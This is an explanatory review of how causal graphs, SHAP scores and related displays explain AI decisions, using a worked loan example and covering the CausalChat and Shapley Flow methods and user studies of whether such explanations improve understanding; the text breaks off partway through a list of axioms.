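# Causal graphs as visual explanations of AI decisions: how they are built and whether they help people understand

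## What the displays show and how understanding is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that studies how to show people why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Its usual displays are charts that give each input a score, images with the influential parts coloured in, and short statements of what would have changed the result. Causal graphs are older. Statisticians, epidemiologists and social scientists use them to show what affects what, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each influence. Several research groups have attached scores or images to causal graphs, hoping that people will understand an AI decision better than they would from the scores or images alone.

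### One loan decision, two displays

An imaginary bank uses a program that awards loan applications points based on income, debt and credit score, and approves those that reach 50. One applicant earns 42,000 a year, owes 30,000 and has a credit score of 620. She gets 40 points, so the bank turns her down.

A bar chart of feature scores for this decision starts from the 60 points of the average applicant and divides the shortfall of 20 among the three inputs. In numbers, the bars are these:

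| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 42,000 | −4 |
| Debt | 20,000 | 30,000 | −4 |
| Credit score | 680 | 620 | −12 |

The causal graph for the same decision has five arrows. Income affects debt (in this invented town, people who earn more borrow less), debt affects the credit score, and all three affect approval.

The bar chart leaves out how the inputs affect one another. Someone who reads it will assume that bringing the debt down to the average adds 4 points, for a total of 44 and another refusal. But paying off debt also raises the credit score. If each 1,000 of debt lowers the credit score by 4 points, then paying off 10,000 raises the applicant's from 620 to 660. That adds another 8 points to her total with the bank, so she reaches 52 and gets the loan. The graph shows this route, but it leaves out nearly everything else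 she might want to know. It has no quantities, so it doesn't show that her credit score took three times as many points off her total as her income did. It also contains nothing specific to her, and would look the same for an applicant the bank approved.

### Scores, heat maps and counterfactuals

Feature attribution is the general name for scoring each input by its contribution to one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which takes from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, describe the translation: the prediction is the game and the features are the players. A feature's score is its average marginal contribution, counted from a base value that stands for knowing nothing about the case. In symbols, the score of feature i is

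φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the prediction one would expect on knowing only the features in S, with the rest filled in from other applicants. So the right-hand bracket is what learning feature i adds for someone who already knows S. The fraction with the factorials is a weight. It gives the share of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

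There are four such sets for debt, which can come first (weight 1/3), after income alone (1/6), after the credit score alone (1/6) or last (1/3). The bank's program adds a separate term for each feature. With money in thousands, the points are 60 + 0.5 × (income − 50) − 0.4 × (debt − 20) + 0.2 × (credit score − 680). Learning the debt therefore lowers the prediction by 4 points in all four cases, and the average is −4. If the program ignored the debts of high earners, the four differences would not all be equal, and the average would depend on the weights. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the base value, here 40 − 60 = −20.

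The formula does not include causes, but the method used to fill in unknown features can account for some of the relations between inputs. For example, filling in credit scores from people with similar debts, rather than from people at random, shifts part of the credit score's 12 points onto debt. Shapley Flow instead puts the attribution scores on the arrows of a causal graph.

A heat map shows feature attribution for images and signals by colouring each region according to its estimated influence on the output. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, warn that different techniques often produce different maps for the same image, and that readers outside the field seldom know enough about the technique behind a map to allow for its limits. A heat map also doesn't show why a region influenced the output. If one highlighted the salary line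 on a scanned payslip, the reader would still have to guess whether the salary was too low or the program had misread a digit.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would have given a different output. For the loan, it might say that a credit score of 670 would have led to approval, because the extra 50 points would have added 10 to the bank's score. This describes a change to the program's input, but it may not be possible to raise the applicant's credit score by 50 points without changing the rest of her finances.

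Readers infer more than these displays show. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a credit-limit decision much like the one above. All nine could tell from the SHAP scores which features had mattered most, and in which direction. But four of them also used the sign and size of a score to predict what would happen if the feature changed, so they thought a feature with a negative bar should be increased. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones.

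The same researchers then tested 316 people online. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", which participants could choose on every question. Those who saw only the SHAP scores and a brief note about them chose it on 28.7% of the questions where it was correct. When the scores could answer the question, they were right 67.6% of the time.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

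In a causal graph, an arrow means that changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head, even with the other variables in the graph held fixed. Most causal graphs have no loops, which makes them directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. People draw them from expert knowledge or use an algorithm to generate candidates from data, and some systems, such as CausalChat, also use other sources.

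A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a term for everything the graph omits. For the loan, again in thousands, the equations might be

debt = 30 − 0.2 × income + u₁

credit score = 760 − 4 × debt + u₂

together with the program's own formula for the points. For this applicant u₁ is 8.4 and u₂ is −20. Behind those numbers there might be a spell of illness and a missed payment.

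An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. Writing do(debt = 20) means replacing the equation for debt with the value 20, which removes the arrow from income to debt and leaves the other equations unchanged. This calculation gave the 52 points. Looking up people who already owe 20,000 is different because they also earn more on average, so their approval rate would overstate the effect of repaying a debt. Income is a confounder here, a common cause of debt and approval that makes them vary together beyond any effect of one on the other.

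The credit score is a mediator between debt and approval because it lies on the path from one to the other, and 8 of the 12 points gained by repayment pass through it. Approval is a common effect of income and credit score, so looking at only one outcome can be misleading. The program turned away low earners with poor scores, so the low earners it approved may have excellent ones. An analyst who studies only approved customers may then wrongly conclude that low earners are careful with credit.

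### What an arrow may stand for

The arrows so far have stood for causes in the world, such as the applicant paying off her debt and the credit bureau raising her score some months later. A graph of the program alone has arrows from income, debt and credit score to the points, but none among the inputs, because changing the debt entry doesn't change the credit-score entry. A tester at the bank who changes the debt entry from 30,000 to 20,000 gets 44 points, while a borrower who actually pays off 10,000 gets 52 because her credit score also rises. Both graphs are correct, but a tester using the borrower's graph will think it is wrong, and a borrower using the tester's graph may not bother to repay.

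Readers can also easily mistake a dependence inside the model for a cause in the world. If the points stood for the likelihood of repayment, correcting a clerical error in the credit file would raise the prediction without changing the borrower's ability to repay. Plass and colleagues stress that the relations a model learns from its training data are correlations, and they mention a model for recognising melanoma whose predictions were associated with surgeons' ink marks on the skin. An arrow from ink to diagnosis would describe that model fairly, even though ink marks do not cause melanoma.

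Many programs are too complicated to draw, so researchers fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the program, and draw that instead. LIME, a common method, generates cases similar to the one being explained, runs the program on them, fits a weighted linear formula to the results and keeps only the most important features. Di Martino and Delmastro caution that if the program is strongly non-linear even near the case, the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what produced the output. An arrow in the drawing primarily describes the surrogate rather than the program. If a surrogate for the loan program kept credit score and income but dropped debt, the applicant would conclude that her debt did not matter, even though paying part of it off would get her the loan.

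Other arrows connect stated reasons. A language model that has to justify the refusal might write that her income is modest, that modest incomes lead to missed payments, and that the bank should therefore decline. Someone can turn that text into a graph running from income through risk to refusal, but the graph omits the credit score, which contributed most to the decision. An applicant who thought the graph showed how the program works would look for a second job, but the income entry alone would have to rise by 20,000 to reverse the refusal.

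### What there is to understand

Whether a display helps people understand depends on what they are supposed to understand. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 studies with human participants and found that the behavioural measures concerned three things: the model's rule, the model's errors and the task itself. In the loan example, where the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, the model's rule determines whom the program approves. The task is to judge who would repay, and the errors are approvals of people who would not repay and rejections of people who would. A person could predict all of the program's decisions without knowing which are mistakes.

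Chen and colleagues also proved a result about these three, using causal diagrams of their own. Nearly all explanation methods compute the explanation from the model alone, so once a person has seen the application and the model's output, the explanation gives her no further information about the true answer. It therefore cannot further improve her understanding of the task or of the model's errors unless she brings some knowledge of her own. If the output is hidden, an explanation can still help her understand the model's rule.

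This changes when the reader knows the task. A loan officer who sees that the program gave great weight to something irrelevant can use her experience of lending, together with the display, to suspect an error. The proof assumes that the output is the best the model can do for that input and that people use the available information rationally. It therefore sets an upper limit on how well people can do. Real readers may do much worse, so an explanation could still help merely by getting them to pay attention.

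To study the effect of such prior knowledge, the researchers asked 242 participants to guess whether fictional people earned more than $50,000, given each person's age and education, a model's prediction and a highlighted feature. Participants who saw the features labelled only "A" and "B" had little to reason with and agreed with the model 70.6% of the time. With the real labels, agreement was 54.3%. Among participants who held the expected beliefs, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement was 90.7% when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.6% when the same predictions came with an explanation that contradicted them. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it is evidence about how explanations sway people and only indirectly about the proof.

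### The measures

Studies of explanations use six measures again and again. In the loan example they would look like this:

| Measure | What the participant does | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Task prediction | Predicts whether the program will approve a new applicant | The model's rule |
| Detection of model errors | Judges whether a given decision is wrong | The model's errors |
| Quality of the person's own decision | Decides on the loan with the program's help, and researchers compare the choice with the correct answer | The task |
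| Self-rated understanding | Rates a statement such as "I understand how the program decides" | An impression |
| Trust | Rates trust in the program, or follows or overrules its advice | An attitude, or a habit of reliance |
| System Causability Scale | Rates ten statements about the explanation | An impression |

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used task prediction in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* A simulated AI sorted wavy curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked the stretch. Each of 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. The researchers varied the heat map's position so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch, depending on the group.

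Mean accuracy was 69% with fully correct maps and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% with the less accurate maps. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison between the two best maps was inconclusive. Even with perfect maps, many people stayed near chance, and of the 23 who got at least 80% right, only 12 could name the rule. Doing well at task prediction is therefore evidence of some grasp of the rule, but people can apparently do well without being able to state it. Every group had a heat map, so the study cannot show whether the poor maps misled people or simply didn't help.

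Trust needs more care than the other measures because more trust is not always better. A bank would want trust to rise when the program is right and fall when it is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the incorrect ones, an effect that could easily look like success on a trust questionnaire.

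The System Causability Scale is a questionnaire that Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled on a well-known test of software usability. By causability they mean how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and to the user's satisfaction. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover:

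- whether the data included the known causal factors in enough detail
- whether the respondent understood the explanations in the context of their work
- whether they could change the level of detail
- whether they managed without support
- whether the explanations helped them understand causality
- whether they could use the explanations with what they already knew
- whether the explanations were free of inconsistencies
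- whether most people would learn to understand them quickly
- whether they could do without further references, such as medical guidelines
- whether the explanations arrived promptly and efficiently

The score is the sum divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. In the worked example, one physician gave a standard heart-disease risk calculator 43 points, or 0.86.

Holzinger and colleagues point out that the steps between answers need not be equal, which makes sums and averages questionable. The scale has two other weaknesses that are at least as important. All ten statements are favourable, so someone who strongly agrees with everything gets a perfect score, whereas the usability test that the scale copies alternates favourable and unfavourable statements. The items also have no right answers, so when the physician gave full marks to the item on understanding causality, even though the system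 was a prediction model, the questionnaire could not check whether that understanding was correct.

### Why ratings and performance can part

Ratings measure people's impressions of an explanation, which they usually can't check against the program. In Baer and colleagues' curve experiment, 37% of the people with the worst heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect maps. Yet the group with the worst maps predicted the AI's output barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with perfect maps, and only weakly to moderately.

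Better understanding can lower people's ratings of an explanation. Xuan and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that pointed out when the SHAP scores could not answer a question. In a later test without the chatbot, these participants recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.7%, but they were less likely to rate the explanation as sufficiently detailed than people who had had no chatbot, presumably because they had noticed what was missing. A fuller version of the chatbot also supplied a second display that did answer the question. With this version, recognition reached 65.7% and the rating for detail went back up, while ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly among the groups. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, so people had not just become more willing to answer "cannot tell".

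Questionnaires can fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants chose the age at which to claim a US Social Security pension, with useful explanations, placebo explanations that had the form of a reason but no content, or no explanations. The useful explanations led to clearly better results on objective measures of what people had learned, but participants found the placebos just as satisfying. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations also improved performance significantly, while survey answers showed no significant differences. So although explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), those ratings don't show whether the participants could have predicted or decided anything better.

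Performance also depends on factors other than the explanation, such as how good the AI is. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested models that name human-readable features of an image before giving an answer. The participants were 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 Blackjack players. The models were easier to interpret and people agreed with them more, but accuracy did not rise significantly. People who agree more with a model adopt its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

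Objective measures can also disagree with each other. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One group predicted the AI's answer, while another made the judgement themselves with the AI's advice. Both groups saw two kinds of explanation: photographs of similar meals and lists of the ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicting the AI's answer preferred and trusted the photographs, while those making the judgement preferred and trusted the lists. The researchers suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can skim them. The people making the judgement caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs,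 even though they preferred the lists.

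## CausalChat: where the graph comes from

The bank in the loan example was imaginary, so its causal graph was correct by definition. For a real decision, people who know the subject can draw the graph, an algorithm can infer it from data, or a person can correct an algorithm's draft. *CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that helps with such corrections by asking a language model about the doubtful arrows.

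### Experts, algorithms and corrected drafts

Experts can draw on knowledge that a dataset may not contain, such as how a machine works or which event came first, but they seldom know enough to complete a graph. *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* (2023) makes this point about a condition with biological, psychological and social risk factors, where a graph of all the potential influences would be too complicated to be very useful.

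Causal discovery works from statistical patterns instead. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (2026) describes the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either in the whole dataset or among cases that share the same values of certain other variables. It then adds the arrowheads that these results imply and leaves the other lines without any.

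Other algorithms give each candidate graph a score. GES, which CausalChat uses, adds links one at a time for as long as the score improves, then removes links in the same way. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of cases and L the likelihood of the data under the graph. In this form, lower is better. Every extra link raises the first term, so a link is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than that. Some researchers include a classifier's output among the variables, so that the graph describes the classifier as well as the world.

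In *Visual Causality Analysis Made Practical*, Wang and Mueller (2017) argue that algorithms cannot take in enough domain knowledge to settle every arrow, so a person should finish the graph. Their program drafts a graph and calculates how its BIC score would change without each arrow. An arrow that improves the score gets a green plus, and one that makes it worse gets a red minus. The sign grows with the size of the change, up to 10 points, which statisticians conventionally treat as very strong evidence. In a graph of car data, the researchers added an arrow from engine displacement to fuel economy. It got a red minus because the graph already had a path from displacement through weight to fuel economy, and the extra arrow made the score about 2 points worse. Outcome-Explorer, a display built around a clickable causal graph, has a module for the same kind of editing.

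### Three graphs that fit the same data

In the loan example, income affects debt and debt affects the credit score. People who earn more have better credit scores on average. But among people with the same debt, income has no relation to the credit score, because it affects the score only through debt. An algorithm that finds this pattern removes the line between income and credit score, which leaves income – debt – credit score without arrowheads.

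Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, point out that three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

- A → B → C: income affects debt, and debt affects the credit score
- A ← B ← C: the credit score affects debt, and debt affects income
- A ← B → C: debt affects both income and the credit score

If A → B → C is correct, the probability of any combination of values is P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b). P(a) P(b|a) is the probability of a and b occurring together, which also equals P(b) P(a|b). Substituting this gives P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b), the formula for A ← B → C. Replacing P(b) P(c|b) with P(c) P(b|c) then gives the formula for A ← B ← C. So data that fit one of these graphs fit all three, however many rows there are, unless the analyst makes further assumptions about the form of the relationships.

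The direction of the arrow between debt and credit score matters to the applicant, because repaying part of her debt gets her the loan only if debt affects the score. If the arrow runs the other way, repaying leaves her score unchanged and the bank refuses her again.

The algorithm can determine the direction of the arrows from data when two variables have a common effect. Suppose income and illness vary independently and both affect debt. Among people with equal debts, income and illness become related, much as looking only at approved customers distorted the link between income and credit score. Neither a chain nor a common cause produces this pattern, so the algorithm can point both arrows at debt.

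### Unmeasured causes and wrong tests

All of this assumes that the dataset includes every common cause. Suppose unrecorded spells of unemployment raised people's debts and lowered their credit scores. Debt and credit score would then vary together even if repaying a debt had no effect on the score. Averin and colleagues show that an algorithm that assumes no hidden causes will draw a line between two such variables.

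The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, drops this assumption. It puts a small circle at the end of a line when the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. An arrowhead at debt means that debt does not cause the variable at the other end. If the tests put arrowheads at both ends, neither variable causes the other and they must share a hidden cause. FCI thus "tolerates and sometimes discovers unknown confounding variables" (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*).

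Even with FCI, the algorithm can remove a real link when effects cancel out. In the loan model, each extra 1,000 of income lowers debt by 200, which raises the credit score by 0.8 points. If the credit bureau also deducted 0.8 points for each extra 1,000 of income, income and credit score would look unrelated, and the algorithm would remove the link between them. The independence tests can also be wrong, especially in small samples, and according to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, a single wrong result can affect the whole graph.

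### How CausalChat questions a language model

A CausalChat user loads a table of data, and GES drafts a graph. In the graph panel, a line's colour shows the sign of an effect and its thickness shows the strength. Plain blue lines join variables that GES linked without finding a direction. Dotted lines mark suggestions from the language model GPT-4 that the data have not yet confirmed.

When the user clicks on a link between A and B, the program sends GPT-4 ten questions, five in each direction. The five about A's effect on B cover whether A causes B in general, and whether higher A causes higher B, higher A causes lower B, lower A causes higher B and lower A causes lower B. GPT-4 answers each with a rating from 1 (not significant) to 4 (highly significant). Because its answers vary, the program sends every question ten times and keeps the most frequent rating. It also prompts GPT-4 to justify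 that rating.

The debate chart shows the ratings as bars, with A as the cause on one side and B as the cause on the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example from US counties that links the share of people in fair or poor health to life expectancy. On the general question, the language model rated poor health as the cause at 4 and the reverse at 2, meaning doubtful. The bars for "more poor health, shorter lives" and "less poor health, longer lives" were also long, while those for the opposite combinations were short. A model that agreed with any causal statement would produce long bars everywhere, so the chart is a rough check on consistency.

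A second chart lists possible confounders and mediators for the pair, and a third lists factors that might influence a single variable. The user can read GPT-4's reasons and then set the link's direction, delete the link or add a variable.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such answers are in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They asked 12 open-weight language models, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, whether the first variable directly causes the second. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of the pairs in which the first variable affects the second only through others, 36.0% of those in which the arrow runs the other way, and 28.2% of the remaining pairs without an arrow. In more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed links, the models stated a confidence of at least 80%.

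Agreement among five differently worded prompts seemed a more promising sign that a link was correct than the model's stated confidence, although the difference was not statistically significant. With the larger models, keeping only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported cut the number of links by 44.7% and raised the share of correct ones from 25.0% to 33.1%. About two in three remaining links were still wrong when judged against the published graphs. Those graphs may omit some real links, and the error rates need not hold for GPT-4 or newer models. CausalChat also has an advantage over this test because its users mostly ask about links that an algorithm has already found in data. But repeating the same question ten times gives little protection against a mistake that the model makes consistently.

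### A hobbyist redraws the causes of fuel economy

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the program with an invented user, a car hobbyist called Oscar, and a real dataset that records eight attributes of 398 cars, including weight, horsepower, number of cylinders and miles per gallon. GES leaves four links without a direction. One is between the number of cylinders and displacement, the volume that the cylinders sweep. Oscar opens the debate chart, where the bars for cylinders as the cause are much longer. He reads the justification and points the arrow from cylinders to displacement.

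He then looks for missing variables. GPT-4 suggests engine technology as a confounder of displacement and horsepower, and choice of material as an influence on weight. Both appear in the graph with dotted lines because the dataset has no column for either. The graph then better reflects modern cars, whose engines can produce more power from less displacement.

Oscar also wants a heavy car that accelerates quickly, so he clicks on that unlikely combination in the debate chart. GPT-4 proposes torque, the engine's twisting force, and Oscar inserts it as a mediator between weight and acceleration time. The new arrow from weight to torque is there because heavier cars need more torque. But an arrow in a causal graph means that changing the first variable changes the second, and filling the boot with bricks makes a car heavier without changing its maximum torque. GPT-4's suggestion is good design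 advice, but readers will take the arrow to mean that adding weight increases torque.

### Six students and nine undirected links

Zhang and colleagues tested a reduced version, CausalChat Lite, on six university students with no expertise in epidemiology. After a tutorial and a quiz on causal graphs, each student got a graph with five variables about health in US counties and nine undirected links. They could set a link's direction, remove it, or add a confounder or a mediator.

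Every student went through three stages in the same order and resolved three links of their choice in each. The first stage showed how each change affected the BIC. The second added GPT-4's answers as text, and the third added CausalChat's charts.

| Result | BIC only | With GPT-4's text | With CausalChat's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links resolved wrongly | 5 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Confounders found | 0 | 4 | 7 |
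| Mediators found | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Average time per link | not compared | 3.3 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Average confidence rating | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The comparison between the last two columns matters most, because both stages used the same language model. It suggests that the charts made GPT-4's answers much easier to use, which fits the students' complaints about the amount of text. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the stages were in a fixed order. The researchers think that students left the hardest links until last, which would make the final result more impressive. But by then the students had also practised on six links and read GPT-4's answers about the same five variables. Ratings and performance again diverged between the first two stages, when confidence rose even though errors increased from five to seven.

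The students could see a causal graph at every stage, so the study cannot show whether a graph improves people's understanding. It tested tools for editing the graph, which described public health rather than an AI's decision.

Three researchers in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology also tried the program on a graph with two undirected links and one arrow that pointed the wrong way. All three corrected it. They praised CausalChat as a source of ideas, but two worried about the uncertainty in GPT-4's answers. One of these two suggested adding a disclaimer that some arrows may be missing or point the wrong way.

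### Experts judge learned graphs

Schulz, Carus and colleagues (2024) compared graphs from different sources more directly in *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*. They wanted to generate artificial patient records from a graph that doctors could inspect. Their data were cancer records of adults in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein diagnosed with lung cancer between 2016 and 2021.

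Two of the five algorithms they tried could handle the full dataset and still produce a graph of readable size. TARM, a statistical method, looks for events that often precede others. Such methods handle routine procedures poorly because a procedure like blood sampling follows so many events that everything seems to lead to it. DYNOTEARS, a causal discovery method for data over time, is meant to separate causes from such coincidences. The two graphs shared at most 49% of their arrows, even though they came from the same patients' data.

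Eight medical experts evaluated the graphs without knowing which method had produced which. They rated the DYNOTEARS graph as more interpretable and its arrows as more meaningful, though they found arrows that made no sense in both graphs. They judged a third graph the most interpretable and the most reliable. It was built by hand from the medical literature for Synthea, a program that generates artificial patient records.

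This evidence is thin. The researchers revised the questionnaire after three evaluations because experts had said they had nothing to compare the graphs with. They report only the revised version. The published shares of 80% and 60% are impossible with eight respondents but possible with five. The researchers also introduced the hand-made graph as a "gold standard", which may have raised expectations of it. They attribute part of its appeal to its orderly layout. The experts judged whether arrows looked plausible, which does not establish that the arrows are correct.

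*Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2025) combined data and expertise from the start in an application for the French breadmaking industry. The data had 27 sensory measurements, such as dough stickiness, from 287 observations. Experts divided breadmaking into six stages, and the algorithm could not draw an arrow from a later stage to an earlier one. This rule determines the direction of many arrows that the data would leave open, but not of arrows between measurements from the same stage.

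Users could add and delete arrows, estimate the effect of an intervention and test whether two variables were independent given others. An assistant based on ChatGPT explained the results. Three modelers and one breadmaking researcher gave feedback over three sessions of about an hour each. They found the assistant's answers far too long, and one said they had not bothered to read them. Two found the assistant useful for keeping track of what they had done. Its answers about breadmaking were less useful, and one participant noticed inconsistencies when it went into detail about the nature of a variable.

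One of CausalChat's answers shows how easily fluent text can go beyond what a graph supports. A test had found that the colour and thickness of bread were related even among loaves of equal crispiness. The assistant explained this correctly, then warned that adjusting the process to change the colour might also change the thickness. The test doesn't support that warning. Colour and thickness could share a cause, such as the amount of dough, and a baker might be able to change one without affecting the other.

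### Making doubtful arrows look doubtful

All the arrows in a neat causal graph look equally well supported unless the designer marks the differences. CausalChat marks some of them by using dotted lines for links that have no data behind them. But when Oscar pointed the arrow from cylinders to displacement, the link came from data and its direction came from GPT-4. The blue line turned into a green arrow that looked the same as those whose direction GES had found.

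*A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis* (Xie, Du and Wu, 2020) presents a program called Causality Explorer. The thickness of each link in its graph depends on how much worse the graph's BIC would be without that link. The researchers call this quantity uncertainty, although a higher value means more confidence. Causes always sit above their effects, so the graph needs no arrowheads and stays readable with 100 variables.

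Line thickness measures only how much a link helps the graph fit the data. For many common models, A → B → C and A ← B ← C fit equally well, so the data can strongly support a link without showing its direction, even though the layout forces every link to run downwards. A false link can also have a thick line, because a hidden confounder can make it fit the data very well. Thickness also tends to increase with the number of cases, so even a weak effect may get a thick line in a large dataset.

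In one of Xie and colleagues' two case studies, two analysts examined data on 3,500 college students to find out why some dropped out. A thick link from home region to high school matched what the analysts knew and increased their confidence in the rest of the graph. They did not expect the link from a student's major to dropping out. When they used the program to simulate putting everyone into a special class for students with high entrance marks, the dropout rate rose from 1.3% to 7%. The analysts suspected competitive pressure and proposed counselling. But the college had selected the students in that class, and the dataset did not include their entrance marks. If those students differed from the others in ways that affect dropping out, the simulated increase would include the effect of those differences as well as any effect of the class.

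In the other study, three marketing analysts explored data on 10,000 visits to an online shop. One said the strong lines immediately showed which results were reliable. Another was excited to find so many unfamiliar causes, but asked for more data on the new links because their lines showed high uncertainty. One of these links ran from browser type to operating system, which looks backwards, since people usually choose a browser that runs on the computer they already have. The analysts planned to check their ideas about landing pages with randomised tests.

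These cases show that analysts can read line thickness and that it can prompt them to look for more evidence. We can't tell whether the analysts' conclusions were right, because nobody knew the true graphs. The marketing analysts had helped design the program, so they were unusually well prepared to use it. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the same graph with uniform lines, and Xie and colleagues left a controlled experiment on the uncertainty display to future work.

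## Shapley Flow: putting feature scores on the arrows

The graphs in CausalChat describe a whole dataset, so they look the same for every applicant. A SHAP chart describes one applicant but leaves out how the inputs affect one another. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) combines the two by starting from a finished causal graph and putting a number on each arrow to show how much of one prediction passes through it.

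### Four answers for one applicant

Suppose a bank's program uses only income (I) and credit score (S), and the credit score depends on income and on other factors (U), such as payment history:

S = I + U

output = 5I + 10S

The units are arbitrary. For the baseline applicant, I and U are both 0, so the output is 0. For the applicant who wants an explanation, both are 1, so S is 2 and the output is 25.

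Ordinary SHAP treats the inputs as independent. Raising income (I) from 0 to 1 adds 5 points and raising the credit score (S) from 0 to 2 adds 20, in either order, so income gets 5 and the credit score gets 20. These scores describe the program correctly but could mislead an applicant. If she lost her income, her credit score would fall too, so she would lose 15 points rather than the 5 she might expect.

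Asymmetric Shapley values, a variant from 2019, always count causes before their effects. Raising I to 1 now also raises S to 1, which adds 15 points in total, so income gets 15. Raising S the rest of the way adds 10, which go to the credit score. This chart is also misleading, because if the bank had wrongly recorded her credit score as 0, correcting the entry would add 20 points, twice the 10 shown in the chart.

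*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) averages the scores from both orders. When the credit score comes first, setting it to 2 adds 20 points and leaves income at 0, because changing someone's credit score doesn't change her income. Income then adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 10 points and the credit score gets 15.

Shapley Flow gives four numbers:

| Arrow | Credit |
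|---|---|
| Income → output | 5 |
| Income → credit score | 10 |
| Other factors → credit score | 10 |
| Credit score → output | 20 |

The SHAP scores are on the two arrows into the output. The asymmetric scores are there too: the arrows out of income add up to 15, and the other factors contribute 10. Each set of numbers suits a different question:

| Answer | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Income 5, credit score 20 | What happens if a clerk changes one entry and leaves the other alone? |
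| Income 15, credit score 10 | How much of the result goes back to income, and how much did the credit score add for other reasons? |
| Income 10, credit score 15 | How should the two share the credit if neither order has priority? |
| Shapley Flow's four numbers | By which routes did the points arrive, and what if one link broke? |

For example, if the credit bureau stopped taking income into account, the applicant would lose the 10 points on the arrow from income to credit score. The third answer is the hardest to use because it doesn't match the result of any single change. Its 10 points for income are halfway between the effect of changing the entry and the effect of changing the income itself.

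### How credit travels along the arrows

The applicant's own values are the foreground, and the baseline values are the background. At first, every variable has its background value. Each arrow can pass the new value of the variable at its tail to the variable at its head. Until it does, the variable at the head is still calculated from the tail variable's old value.

The algorithm begins at a variable with no causes in the graph and follows one path at a time to the output. One possible run for the credit example is:

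1. Income → output. The program receives I = 1, and the output rises from 0 to 5.
2. Income → credit score → output. The credit score rises from 0 to 1, and the output rises to 15.
3. Other factors → credit score → output. The credit score rises to 2, and the output rises to 25.

Every arrow on a path gets the full change that the path produced. The arrow from credit score to output is on two paths, so it gets 10 points from each.

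There are four valid orders here, because either income or the other factors can go first, and income can use either of its arrows first. All four give the same credits because the formulas are linear. In general they differ, so the algorithm takes an average:

credit of a path = average over all valid orders of (output after the path − output before it)

credit of an arrow = sum of the credits of all paths that contain it

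Wang and colleagues show why the averaging matters using a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removed one input at a time would give both zero. Averaging gives each input a credit of 1/2, because each comes first in half of the orders.

The algorithm has to finish one path before it starts another. Otherwise, income and the other factors could both update the credit score before either change reached the program. Someone who treated the credit score and the program as a single box couldn't see that delay, so the attribution for an arrow outside the box could depend on whether the analyst had drawn what was inside.

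### Why the solution is unique

This idea of a box also appears in the proof that Shapley Flow's numbers are the only ones that satisfy certain axioms. A boundary divides the graph into data and model. In the credit example, it can run just before the output, so that only the bank's program counts as the model. It can also run just after income and the other factors, which makes the calculation of the credit score part of the model. Wang and colleagues require four things:

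- **Efficiency:** the credits on the arrows that cross any boundary add up to the whole change in the output. Here that is 5 + 20 at the first boundary and 5 + 10 + 10 at the second.
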